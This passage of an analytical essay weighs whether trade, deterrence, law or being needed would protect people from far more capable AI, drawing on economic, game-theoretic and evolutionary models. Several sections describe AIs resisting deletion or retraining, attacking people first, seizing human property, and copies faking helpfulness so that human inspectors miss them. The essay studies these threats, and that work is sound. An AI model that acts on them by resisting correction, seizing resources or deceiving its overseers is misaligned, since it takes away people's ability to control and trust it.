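In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), a post on his blog Noahpinion, the economics writer Noah Smith applies this principle to AI. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but thinks most people could still have well-paid jobs. In his example, an hour with an AI doctor is worth $1,000 and uses one gigaflop of computing power, while an hour with a human doctor is worth $200. The same gigaflop could do $2,000 worth of electrical engineering. It therefore makes sense to use the gigaflop for engineering and send the patient to the human doctor, even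 though the AI is five times better as a doctor.

This works only while computing power is scarce. Smith reposted the essay in 2026 with a preface complaining that many readers had missed this condition. He had claimed only that good jobs were possible, and that one thing that could preserve them was a limit on AI that didn't also limit people. A shortage of chips is such a limit because human brains don't use them, but a shortage of energy would limit people too. If energy were the only limit on building and running more AI, AI's owners might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith therefore favours some legal limit on the land and energy that data centres use.

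If so many chips come into use that a gigaflop rents for $50, the patient can get the AI's better appointment for that price. If five of the human doctor's appointments are worth one of the AI's, she can then charge at most $10. Smith replies that a richer society will keep finding more valuable uses for AI, so the opportunity cost of using it will keep rising. There is some evidence for this. In a June 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that the H100, a widely used AI chip, cost more to rent than three years earlier, even though better chips had since appeared. Smarter models had made each chip more useful.

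But a worker's pay depends on the cost of having a machine do her job, and that cost can fall while chip rents rise. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance on tests of maths, science and games of skill has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about 60 cents in two years. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once using the best models, or billions using efficient open ones. The world has more than three billion workers, so the best AI could stay scarce for some time after cheaper AI had become plentiful.

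### A wage too small to live on

Even with gains from trade, a worker may not earn enough to live. Suppose one running copy of an AI program makes 100 items a day using 50 units of energy. If anyone can start more copies, competition pushes the price of an item down to half a unit of energy. A person who makes two items a day then earns one unit, but she needs three to live. She starves even though, as the theory of comparative advantage predicts, she has a job and her customers benefit from it.

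She would earn more if a shortage of chips kept prices up.

| Price of an item, in units of energy | Person's daily earnings | What an AI instance earns a day after paying for energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 |

She can live on her wages only if an item sells for at least 1.5 units. At that price, each instance earns 100 units a day above its energy costs, so investors have a strong reason to make more chips, which would bring the item's price down again. Better farms and houses could reduce the energy she needs, though her body alone uses about 100 watts.

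*On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone earns. About a billion people in Africa already can't afford a healthy diet, although they have a comparative advantage in something. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, from February 2026, adds that we can't infer from the principle how many jobs there will be or who will receive the gains.

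Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, explains how wages might fall this far. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

Y = A Lᵃ Kᵇ Wᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

Here L is the number of workers, human or artificial, K is capital such as factories, W is land and anything else that investment can't increase, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals what one more worker would add to output. If workers and capital both grow m-fold while land and technology stay the same, the wage is multiplied by m⁻ᶜ. If c is 0.1, a thousandfold increase in both would halve wages, unless technology also doubled what everyone could produce.

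Barnett thinks technology could keep wages up for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but not forever. Even growth of 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, the shortage of land and energy would push wages down.

If all workers are human, starvation eventually stops wages from falling, because the survivors are scarcer and employers have to pay them more. AGI would remove that limit, since employers could replace the dead with machines that need less energy. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within 100.

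### The value of a skill after AGI

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, AI can do any job given enough computing power, and the supply of computing power keeps growing. The wage for a skill s that AI also supplies settles at

W(s) = A × CEU(s)

where CEU(s) is the computing power needed to replace a worker with that skill, and A is now the output that one more unit of computing power produces. If replacing an accountant takes 100 units and each produces $2 an hour, she earns $200 an hour. She would still earn $200 if the economy became a thousand times larger. Employers might leave some other jobs to people, but those would pay less than the computing power needed to automate them.

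Smith expects people's pay to rise as AI makes society richer, but in Restrepo's model pay eventually stops rising and labour's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Eight billion brains would then account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

He also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a few workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people used to, they would produce as much as before. If an efficient economy employs them elsewhere, they must be adding at least that much there. The proof covers wages as a whole, so some workers' wages could still fall.

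The proof also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Restrepo acknowledges it fails if the zone must compete with the rest of the economy for other finite resources, so he and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand the supply of land and energy, which could keep wages up for a long time. But farms need sunlit land, and Barnett's argument gets stronger as more machines compete for it.

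High wages now wouldn't show who is right. In Restrepo's model, if software progress sets the pace of automation, a worker can earn a premium until AI can do her last remaining task, and then her wage drops suddenly. Smith cites similar results by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages collapse, though not to zero, when machines take over the last tasks.

### What happened to the horses

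In Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), Cowen asked where the theory goes wrong for draft horses, which engines had replaced. The United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959, according to a reader's comment on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*. There are now about 6.65 million. Horses could still pull carts, but city land for stables and the time people spent caring for the animals had become more valuable for other purposes. Owners sold many horses for slaughter and bred fewer replacements.

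In *AGI will not make labor worthless*, the economic blogger Maxwell Tabarrok argued that people would still earn wages. *What About The Horses?* (Tabarrok, 2025) answers readers who asked why AI wouldn't replace people as engines replaced horses. He thinks engines could replace horses almost perfectly, but AI can't replace people so completely. He adds that people can use new technology to become more productive, and that people own the AIs and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

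Unlike a horse, a carpenter can use a power saw to get more done, but that doesn't guarantee her a living wage, because a robot can use the saw too. Tabarrok's argument about ownership is stronger, because people can own shares in the companies whose machines replace them, and horses couldn't. His claim that machines replace people only imperfectly depends on whether customers care who does the work.

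### Paying for a person

Customers sometimes do care whether a person did the work. In Patel's interview, the economist Alex Imas, who works at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. When there was only one copy, they offered much more if a person had made it than if an AI had. When there were 500 copies, the price of the human-made print fell a lot, while the price of the AI-made one stayed the same. Imas thinks buyers were paying for a connection with the artist. He expects similar demand for other work, such as a doctor explaining a diagnosis that a machine made. People would then differ from horses, since customers didn't pay extra to have a horse deliver a parcel.

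Starbucks has long been able to automate much of its work, as MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* (2026) points out, but it still employs baristas. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that proof of human involvement will become a luxury status symbol. Demand for such a luxury can support some musicians and potters, but it is less clear that it could support billions of people.

The economist Phil Trammell, also a guest in the interview, doubts that people will spend most of their money on one another. He imagined a Mongolian economist centuries ago predicting that automation would give people all the horses, yogurt and yurts they wanted, and that they would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented many new things to buy, and singers still receive a tiny share of spending. Trammell expects this to happen again, though he thinks it could go either way.

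Patel raised a related problem. People want human baristas but also machine-made goods, while the machines don't want human baristas. Suppose people spend a share h of their income on one another's services and the rest on things machines make. If D is what they receive from property or benefits, their wages from those services add up to

h D / (1 − h)

Wages equal D if h is one half, but only a ninth of D if h is one tenth. If D is zero, wages are zero too, because money keeps flowing to whoever owns the machines and none comes back. Selling personal services can therefore spread property income among more people, but can't replace it.

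### Owning what stays scarce

In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that full automation would probably make most people much better off even if wages fell below subsistence, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Mechanize, the company that published the essay, works on automating jobs, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the arithmetic is sound. The woman who earned one unit of energy a day and needed three could live if she received the other two from property.

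The kind of property matters. When anyone could start more AI instances, each instance earned only enough to pay for its energy, so a share in one would have been worth nothing to her. She would have needed a share in the energy supply. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models this kind of economy, in which production becomes very cheap but land, energy connections and specialised computing capacity stay scarce. People can then use the money they save on cheap goods to bid for the scarce ones. A family that owns its home and some land could become rich, while its tenants might become poorer even though almost everything except rent had become cheaper.

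People who own nothing would need benefits or charity, and Barnett's long-term optimism depends partly on these. He also warns that people could lose their property through expropriation or revolution, while Smith worries that AI might one day demand to own the means of production. Having owned shares would do little to help people in either case.

### Why people don't trade with ants

All this assumes that the stronger party is willing to trade. People who doubt that it would be often say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), writing for the research group AI Impacts, thinks they are wrong about why we don't. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as cleaning pipes, finding leaks and chasing away other insects. A colony of a million eats about two kilograms a day, which might cost $3. Grace estimates that the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria for about $5 a day,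 while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour.

Ants could do useful work for us, such as sweeping the floor, but we can't force them to do it. According to Grace, we don't hire them because we can't tell them what we want or promise to pay them. Even a simple agreement, in which the ants left the house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden, would benefit both sides. AI systems can talk to us, so an inability to communicate wouldn't stop them from trading with us.

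This is a good objection to the ant comparison, but being able to talk isn't enough for trade. Grace notes that ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise from five minutes earlier. People can remember promises, but might not be able to check whether a far more capable AI had kept a complicated one. Grace also grants that ants can do things people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything people can. Her argument for trade therefore works only if people can still do something useful for less than the AI's alternatives would cost, and each side can trust the other enough to make a deal.

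*I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a 2024 reply to Smith, objects that the theory depends on simplifying assumptions that would break down with strong AI, including the assumption that dealing with a trading partner takes no effort. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines a toddler offering to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler may be less bad at cooking than at anything else, but most parents would pay to keep him out of the kitchen. If people were slow and unreliable by an AI's standards, supervising them might likewise take more effort than their work saved.

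### When taking pays better than trading

Yudkowsky argues in the MIRI essay that trade might not protect people even if they did useful work. Ricardo's arithmetic shows that trading is better than having no contact, but a stronger party may also be able to take what the weaker one owns. Yudkowsky points out that Europeans didn't always gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land. French and British traders bought furs from indigenous hunters for generations because the hunters could get them more cheaply than the traders could, but settlers who wanted farmland had less use for the hunters.

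If g is what the stronger party gains by trading, s is what it could make with the weaker party's resources, and k is what it would lose by seizing them, trading pays better only if

g > s − k

The woman who needs three units of energy a day makes two items with them. An AI instance could make six. Even if she gave away everything she made, an owner of AI who cared only about items would gain four more a day by taking her energy and letting her die, unless k was at least that large. (The next section covers what property law and deterrence can do to raise k.)

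Yudkowsky's argument holds only if the stronger party can use the resources better, can take them easily, and doesn't care enough about the weaker party to hold back. A shortage of chips would make the first condition less likely to hold, because a stronger party whose chips were already fully powered would gain nothing from the weaker party's energy until more chips arrived. The scarcity that keeps wages up in Smith's argument could therefore also make robbery less attractive for a while.

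*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* adds that trade in Ricardo's sense requires both sides to be free to refuse. Horses never had that freedom. In Ricardo's original example, England and Portugal exchange cloth and wine. If an English dictator conquered Portugal, he could still use comparative advantage to decide which country should make which. The Portuguese might keep their jobs in the vineyards, but he would decide how much of the wine they received.

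## Could deterrence or law protect the weaker party?

The Portuguese would get better terms if they could make the dictator lose more by conquering them than the wine was worth, or if he had to obey a law he couldn't change. Deterrence and law both raise k, the amount a stronger party loses by seizing what it wants. Unlike trade, they can protect a party that has nothing to sell.

### Why the poorer side fights harder

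In *The Paradox of Power* (1991), the economist Jack Hirshleifer observed that poorer or smaller sides in a conflict often narrow the gap with their rivals. He argued that they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting.

In his model, each side divides its resources between production and fighting. Everything the two sides produce goes into one pool, and fighting determines how they share it. Heley (2022), in an implementation also called *The Paradox of Power*, gives a general formula for the pool, which allows the two sides' work to be worth more together than apart. In the simplest case, the pool is just the sum of what they produce. If the sides spend F₁ and F₂ on fighting, the first side's share is

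p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

where m is the decisiveness of the conflict. A side that spends twice as much as its rival gets twice as large a share if m is 1, and 64 times as large a share if m is 6.

Suppose m is 1 and the sides have 100 and 50 units of resources. Each does best by putting 37.5 units into fighting. That leaves 75 for the pool, which they split equally, so each ends with 37.5. They fight equally hard because moving one unit from production to fighting shrinks the pool by one unit, whichever side moves it. But the poorer side has to put three-quarters of its resources into fighting, while the richer side puts in only three-eighths.

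The two sides end up equal as long as the poorer one has enough resources to match what the richer one puts into fighting. It can't do this if the richer side has more than (2 + m)/m times its resources, which is three times when m is 1. If the richer side has 130 and the poorer side has 20, the poorer side puts all 20 into fighting and the richer side puts in about 35. The poorer side still gains a lot, but it ends up with less than the richer side.

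| Starting resources | Conditions | Richer side ends with | Poorer side ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 50 | Equal skill, m = 1 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 130 and 20 | Equal skill, m = 1 | 60 | 35 |
| 100 and 50 | The richer side fights 4 times as effectively, m = 1 | 50 | 25 |
| 100 and 50 | The richer side fights 100 times as effectively, m = 1 | 87 | 7 |
| 100 and 50 | Equal skill, m = 6 | 30 | 10 |

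The poorer side's advantage therefore depends on the two sides being about equally good at fighting. If each unit the richer side spends is as effective as four of the poorer side's, the poorer side has to spend everything to keep the gap at two to one. If each unit is as effective as a hundred, the poorer side loses nearly everything. More decisive conflict (a higher m) can also widen the gap, and Hirshleifer noted that the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. A large difference in capability would probably make one side much more effective at fighting, so a far less capable party could expect little protection from the paradox.

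All of these fights are wasteful, because the two sides end with much less than the 150 they started with. If they start with 130 and 20, a fight leaves the richer side with 60 and the poorer side with 35. If the richer side handed over 20 instead, it would keep 110 and the poorer side would have 40, so both would be better off. Hirshleifer thought his paradox helped explain why politics moves income from rich to poor. Deterrence can work in the same way, without anyone fighting, as long as both sides trust the deal.

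### Promises that a shift in power undoes

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states go to war when a deal would spare both sides the damage. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* summarises his two main answers. States have private information about their own strength, which they have reason to exaggerate, and they may be unable to commit to keeping an agreement.

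Suppose a war destroys a fraction d of the total and the winner takes the rest. If one side wins with probability p, it can expect p(1 − d), and the other side (1 − p)(1 − d). If the odds are even and the war destroys a fifth, each side expects 40 percent, so any division that gives both more than that is better than fighting. But if each side believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56 percent, and no division can give both that much.

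The commitment problem can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose people and an AI share resources that yield one unit a decade. People have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now, but in ten years they will have only a 10 percent chance. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the resources. If people fight now, they can expect 0.72 units in each of the next two decades, or 1.44 in total. If they keep the peace, the AI might let them have everything for the first decade. In the second, the AI could expect 0.72 from a war and wouldn't accept less, so people would get at most 0.28. Peace would therefore give people at most 1.28 units in total, less than they could expect from fighting now.

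Both sides would prefer a treaty that gave people three-quarters in both decades to a war now. People would get 1.5, and the AI would get 0.5 instead of the 0.16 it could expect from the war. But once the AI grew stronger, it could break the treaty and expect 0.72 for the second decade instead of 0.25. People can foresee this, so they may attack while they are still likely to win, and the AI may attack first because it expects them to.

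In this example, people are stronger at first, but the AI's weakness doesn't make it safe, because people have reason to fear what it will become. If people's chance of winning fell only from 90 to 80 percent, they could get up to 1.84 by keeping the peace and would have no reason to attack. Slowing the shift in power can therefore prevent a war.

### Would people and AI be able to make peace?

Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's reasoning to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. He argues that AIs with roughly human abilities, conflicting goals and enough coordination to fight would find peace with humans unusually hard to negotiate.

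He expects sudden shifts in power, because AI systems sometimes gain abilities abruptly as developers train them with more data and computing power, and because AIs might improve themselves. One of his precedents is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon. The obvious bargains could also shift power. Agreeing to an off switch would weaken an AI in every later negotiation, and letting the AI improve itself would weaken people. He compares this to a dispute over the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground can threaten the other side.

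People and AIs might also disagree about who would win a war between them. Nobody has fought such a war, and an AI's score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how it would do in battle. Goldstein adds that people may be overconfident because they are used to thinking of AIs as docile.

A war between humans and AIs might be hard to limit. Armies often spare civilians or stop at a river because each side expects the other to do the same. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. But an AI may have no civilians for humans to spare, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests making the two sides more alike, for example by giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica. He also proposes measuring what AIs can do more accurately and capping how fast they improve.

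The cap follows most directly from the model, because it would make the shift gradual. But the declining side could still lose nearly everything without a war. Its chance of winning one would fall each year, so it would have to accept a smaller and smaller share. Once people had only a 1 percent chance of winning, they would be better off accepting anything above 0.8 percent of the total than fighting.

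### Giving AIs the right to make contracts

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose making peace more valuable than victory. Under present law, AI systems are property, so a company can delete or retrain one whose goals differ from its own. An AI that understands this has a reason to resist, and other people have a reason to help the company stop it. Salib and Goldstein represent the result with these payoffs:

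| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | 5,000 for the AI, 0 for people |
| The AI leaves people alone | 0 for the AI, 5,000 for people | 3,000 each |

An attack here means anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting an AI down. The choice of whether to attack is a prisoner's dilemma, like the game in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and each gets 1,000 instead of the 3,000 it would get if neither attacked.

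Threatening AIs with punishment wouldn't help much, since they already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help. With these payoffs, people could give an obedient AI 1,500 and keep 3,500, and both would prefer that to fighting. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no such division would work, because the AI would need more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, for a total above 4,000. The AI might also doubt that people would keep honouring a right that requires them to give up so much.

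Humans and AIs couldn't sign a contract not to fight, because the winner of a war would leave no court to enforce it. A court can enforce smaller bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them, as companies already can. They wouldn't give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves. In their model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could get from a successful attack.

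Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But with a large enough discount, no number of trades would suffice. If each trade is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series adds up to only 3/0.001, or 3,000. The total can exceed 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06 percent per trade. The payoffs are invented, so these percentages aren't forecasts, but an impatient AI, or one that expected the arrangement to collapse, might prefer to attack.

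Even if trade is worth more than victory, each side has to trust the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if one side expects an attack, its best reply is still to attack. Let V be the total value of continued trade to each side, and q the chance that the other side will cooperate. Cooperating is better only if

q > 1,000 / (V − 4,000)

If V is 6,000, each side has to think the other more likely than not to cooperate, but if V is 14,000, a 10 percent chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would also help here by signalling that people intend to keep trading.

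They also cite evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and when researchers gave Israelis a chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares, those Israelis became more likely to vote for peace. But the people in these cases had similar abilities, so the cases are weak evidence about parties whose abilities are far apart.

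One worry is that AIs would use their earnings to become strong enough to win a war. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI would still compare the value of victory with the value of trade, and that people could withdraw its legal rights if it used its wealth to become more dangerous. The threat of losing those rights would deter an AI only while people could still enforce it.

Trade can also prevent the early war in the two-decade example. Suppose it raises peaceful output from 1 unit a decade to 1.5. If the AI gives people all the output in the first decade, they do better by keeping the peace, even if they get only 0.08 units in the second, which is all they could then expect from fighting. Their share of output in the second decade would be about 5 percent.

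### Hanson's case for shared law

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people should worry less about whether robots share their values than about whether robots share their laws. In a passage from *Prefer Law to Values*, which the Foresight Institute reproduces under the same title, he compares a future among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have few skills to offer, so they mostly want a country that respects their property. He expects people to live comfortably on their savings if robots "use the same law to keep the peace among themselves" as they use with people.

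The law would protect people because robots would need the same law for their own dealings. A robot that saw a court give a pensioner's house to a stronger neighbour might wonder whether its own factory would be next, and would spend more on guards and lend less to strangers. If people owned 1 percent of all wealth, taking it would make the robots only about 1 percent richer, and even a slight loss of confidence in property rights could cost them more than that. So people might be safer owning a small share of wealth than a large one.

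The robots could avoid this loss if they could take people's property without making one another nervous, perhaps by writing a law that protected every owner except humans. In the American South before the Civil War, courts enforced contracts and property rights among slaveholders while treating enslaved people as property. Everyone could see who the exception applied to, so it didn't make slaveholders feel less secure about their own land.

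The Portuguese Inquisition fits Hanson's argument better. Salib and Goldstein quote a historian's account of how it seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchant, because they couldn't recover a loan if the Inquisition imprisoned the borrower. Robbing a vulnerable group did damage the wider economy, as Hanson's argument implies, but the Inquisition kept seizing wealth anyway.

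In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson recommends that people and robots live among each other and settle disputes through the same institutions, so that some alliances include both. If robots and people owned companies together, for example, a law against human owners would hurt robots too. This conflicts with Goldstein's idea of a separate AI territory. A border might help limit a war, but it would also make people easier to single out.

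One reader of *Prefer Law to Values* objected that if we can build robots that want to obey the law, we can presumably give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that an AI that wanted us to be happy would be far better for us than one that merely traded with us. Both points are sound, but Hanson's proposal is most useful if attempts to give AIs good values fail, because robots could still obey the law out of self-interest, as many people do.

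### How long each protection would last

A weaker party can deter an attack if it can do enough damage in return, even if it would lose the war. Suppose a small country has ten missiles, and a surprise attack has a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance that at least one survives is 65 percent, which may be enough to discourage the attack. If the attacker's sensors improve until each missile has a 99 percent chance of being destroyed, that chance falls below 10 percent. Deterrence can therefore disappear quickly, even though the weaker side has as many weapons as before.

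People could also threaten to destroy what an AI wanted, as retreating armies have burned their own crops. Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would do this automatically after an AI takeover, like the Soviet "Dead Hand", which could launch nuclear missiles even if the country's leaders were dead. Such a system would work only if the AI couldn't disable it first, and triggering it by accident might destroy things people also needed.

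Goldstein accepts that his model stops applying when the gap between the two sides becomes extreme, since people don't weigh the costs of war before stepping on an ant-hill. A commenter on *Will AI and humanity go to war*, a forum post introducing his paper, said that working out how to negotiate with humans seems like only a small part of the ants' survival problem.

Shared law might last longer, because it depends on how much the strong need it among themselves. They could become a million times more capable than people and still need a way to settle their own disputes. But a powerful AI might simply take what people own. Yudkowsky raised this doubt about trade, and *Might law save us from uncaring AI* raises it about law, though its author later found it somewhat less convincing. Law can prevent such a seizure only while the strong would lose a lot by breaking it. The norm against conquest,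 which has helped weak states survive since 1945, has likewise depended on strong states being willing to enforce it.

Law would offer much less protection against a singleton, which has no equals to keep peace with. Salib and Goldstein point out that copies of the first human-level AI could also act as a single decision-maker, because they might share the same goals and coordinate very well. Such copies would have few disputes for a court to settle, and they could seize people's property without fearing for their own.

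## Does being needed keep the less capable safe?

AIs that had no use for courts might still need people to run power stations and replace broken chips. Butler thought such a need would make machines kind. Need alone clearly isn't enough, since farmers need their cows and slaughter them anyway. Being needed protects the weaker party only if the stronger one does better by treating it well.

Biologists call a relationship that benefits both species a mutualism. Soybeans, for example, house bacteria in their roots, feed them, and receive nitrogen in a form the plants can use. Supplying nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could use to multiply. When researchers stopped some of the bacteria from supplying it, the plants gave those bacteria less oxygen, and they multiplied less. The bacteria do better by helping because the plants penalise the ones that don't.

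A mutualism can break down when one side gets what it needs elsewhere. Researchers compared bacteria from clover plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years with bacteria from unfertilised plots. Plants grew less well with the bacteria from the fertilised plots. The fertilised clover needed less nitrogen from its bacteria, and the bacteria had evolved to be less helpful.

### Why a shared benefit isn't enough

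Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT tested Butler's idea with a mathematical model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, an AI lineage consists of many copies that share a design and infrastructure. A generation is one cycle of training and release, lasting about three months to a year. In each generation, a self-directed copy uses all its resources to make more copies, while a helpful one devotes a fraction c of its resources to a service to people, such as public health. Later copies inherit the lineage's tendency to help.

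Suppose c is 10 percent and a helpful lineage competes with a self-directed one of the same size. The helpful lineage's work makes people richer, so they buy more chips for AIs of both kinds. Both lineages grow faster by the same factor, so the helpful one still falls 10 percent further behind each generation. After ten generations, its share of the AI population has dropped from half to about a quarter. An orchard owner who keeps bees has the same problem. Her bees also pollinate her neighbours' trees, and the neighbours can sell their apples for less because they have no hives to look after.

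Selection can therefore remove helpfulness even from AIs that couldn't survive without people. Butler's writing hides this problem because he describes machines as a group with a single interest. A singleton would have a single interest. If it needed people, it would get the whole benefit of keeping them healthy, which would give it a reason to do so, as a farmer has a reason to feed her cows.

### Helping as insurance

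Helpfulness can survive competition if people favour the copies that help them. In the model, a disaster, such as a flaw in shared software or a loss of power, strikes all the copies in a lineage with probability p in each generation, and they then need repair. People repair a helpful copy with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they direct their help.

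Suppose people never make mistakes and AIs can't repair themselves. If a share f of a lineage's copies helps people, only that share recovers from a disaster. Apart from a constant, the lineage's average growth rate is

p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − c f)

which is highest when f = p/c. With a 2 percent chance of disaster and a 10 percent cost of helping, the best share is 0.20. If no copies help, the first disaster wipes out the lineage. If they all help, the lineage survives every disaster but grows slowly the rest of the time. After 100 generations that include two disasters, a lineage in which a fifth of the copies help would be about 170 times as large as one in which they all do. Helping works as insurance, and selection favours only as much of it as pays. Ada hedged in the same way when she put 40 percent of her stake on tails, although heads was likelier.

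When people make mistakes and AIs can do some repairs themselves, the favoured share becomes

f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)h/r

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. Here r is 2s − 1, which is how much likelier people are to repair a helpful copy than a self-directed one. The ratio h is the AI's capacity to repair itself divided by people's capacity to repair it. The second term allows for self-directed copies that people repair by mistake, which get the insurance without paying for it. The third allows for self-repair, which makes the insurance less valuable.

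These are the results when p is 0.02 and c is 0.10:

| How often people direct repairs correctly (s) | AI's self-repair relative to human repair (h) | Share of copies that help |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.20 |
| 95% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0 | 0.08 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 95% | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0.21 | 0 |

Helpfulness disappears once AIs can do about a fifth as much repair on themselves as people can, no matter how well people judge them. If people misjudge them 15 percent of the time, it disappears even among AIs that can't repair themselves at all.

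Some helpfulness might survive, but not enough to keep people alive. Suppose people would eventually die out unless at least 15 percent of copies helped them. Even with perfect judgement, they would be safe only while the AIs' self-repair stayed below about 5 percent of human repair. If the AIs couldn't repair themselves, people would still have to judge correctly more than 95 percent of the time.

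People could improve these odds by also rewarding helpful copies when nothing has gone wrong. If B is the reward, as a fraction of a copy's normal growth, every copy helps when

r B ≥ c

This is much like Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of kinship. At 95 percent accuracy, a reward worth about 11 percent of normal growth would make up for the 10 percent an AI loses by helping. But people can give such a reward only while they control something the AIs can use, such as money, data or chips.

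### How the incentive can disappear

Suppose human technicians can repair only so many machines. If the AI population grows tenfold, each copy gets a tenth as much human repair, so h might rise from 0.03 to 0.3. Helpfulness would then die out, even though the AIs had become no better at repairing themselves. If AIs can keep multiplying without human repair, helpfulness eventually disappears for good. Otherwise, disasters keep reducing their numbers, and helpfulness may return. This dilution matters mainly for physical repairs because, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge, one software patch can repair any number of copies.

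AIs could also give up growth to repair themselves. With c at 10 percent and perfect human judgement, a lineage that helps people gets, for each unit of growth it gives up, ten times the repair that people give a single copy. Selection favours helping as long as a unit of growth given up for self-repair brings less repair than that. If it brings even slightly more, the favoured lineage still gives up growth for repair, but it stops helping people altogether and repairs itself instead.

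People may also stop checking which AIs have been helpful, because checking takes effort and everyone benefits from it, including people who never check. In the model, people inherit a tendency to check or not. If the benefits are shared equally, those who check leave fewer descendants and gradually vanish. Even if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, there have to be enough of them to influence the AIs. If people who check are always right and the rest choose at random, then with the numbers in the table and no self-repair, more than 71 percent of people would have to check before selection favoured any helpfulness.

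This is the least realistic part of the model, because people don't inherit a fixed habit of inspecting machines. They pay inspectors to check food and aircraft, and taxpayers share the cost. Lo and Zhao grant that institutions could change the result. But paying inspectors would solve the problem only if they could tell real help from a good imitation.

Harsh punishment can make faking help more common. In one example, helping slows an AI's growth by 10 percent, faking help slows it by 15 percent, and people misjudge a tenth of the AIs that don't fake. If people cut the growth of copies they judge self-directed by 30 percent, the helpful copies do best. If they cut it by 90 percent, the helpful copies keep only 82 percent of their normal growth on average, because people punish some of them by mistake. People never catch the fakers, which keep 85 percent.

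### When luck decides

Butler's hope is best supported in the model when AIs can't repair themselves at all. If self-directed AIs harm people, the human population shrinks and can do fewer repairs. Disasters then reduce the AI population more, so the harm decreases and the human population recovers. Lo and Zhao prove that, under their assumptions, such AIs can't drive the human population to zero.

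This protects human existence but doesn't make life good. In one simulation, humans declined until the AI population collapsed, and then both grew again. The recovery would do little for a person born during the decline. The proof also assumes that a population can shrink to any fraction of its former size and still regrow, but a real population of a few hundred people could die out through bad luck, as small groups of Neanderthals may have done.

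When AIs can repair themselves, the timing of disasters may determine whether people survive. Lo and Zhao simulated a world in which disasters struck in a tenth of AI generations, helping people carried a 20 percent penalty, and people directed repairs correctly 98 percent of the time. Humans needed help from about a third of the AI copies. At first fewer than that helped, but the human population was growing, which made helping more worthwhile because more people could do more repairs. The AI population was also growing, which increased the harm from its self-directed members.

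In 52 percent of 1,000 runs, helpfulness passed the level humans needed within ten human generations, and the human population kept growing from then on. In one such run, five disasters struck the AIs during the first human generation, which gave people time to become useful enough. Only one disaster struck the AIs in that period in a run that ended badly for people.

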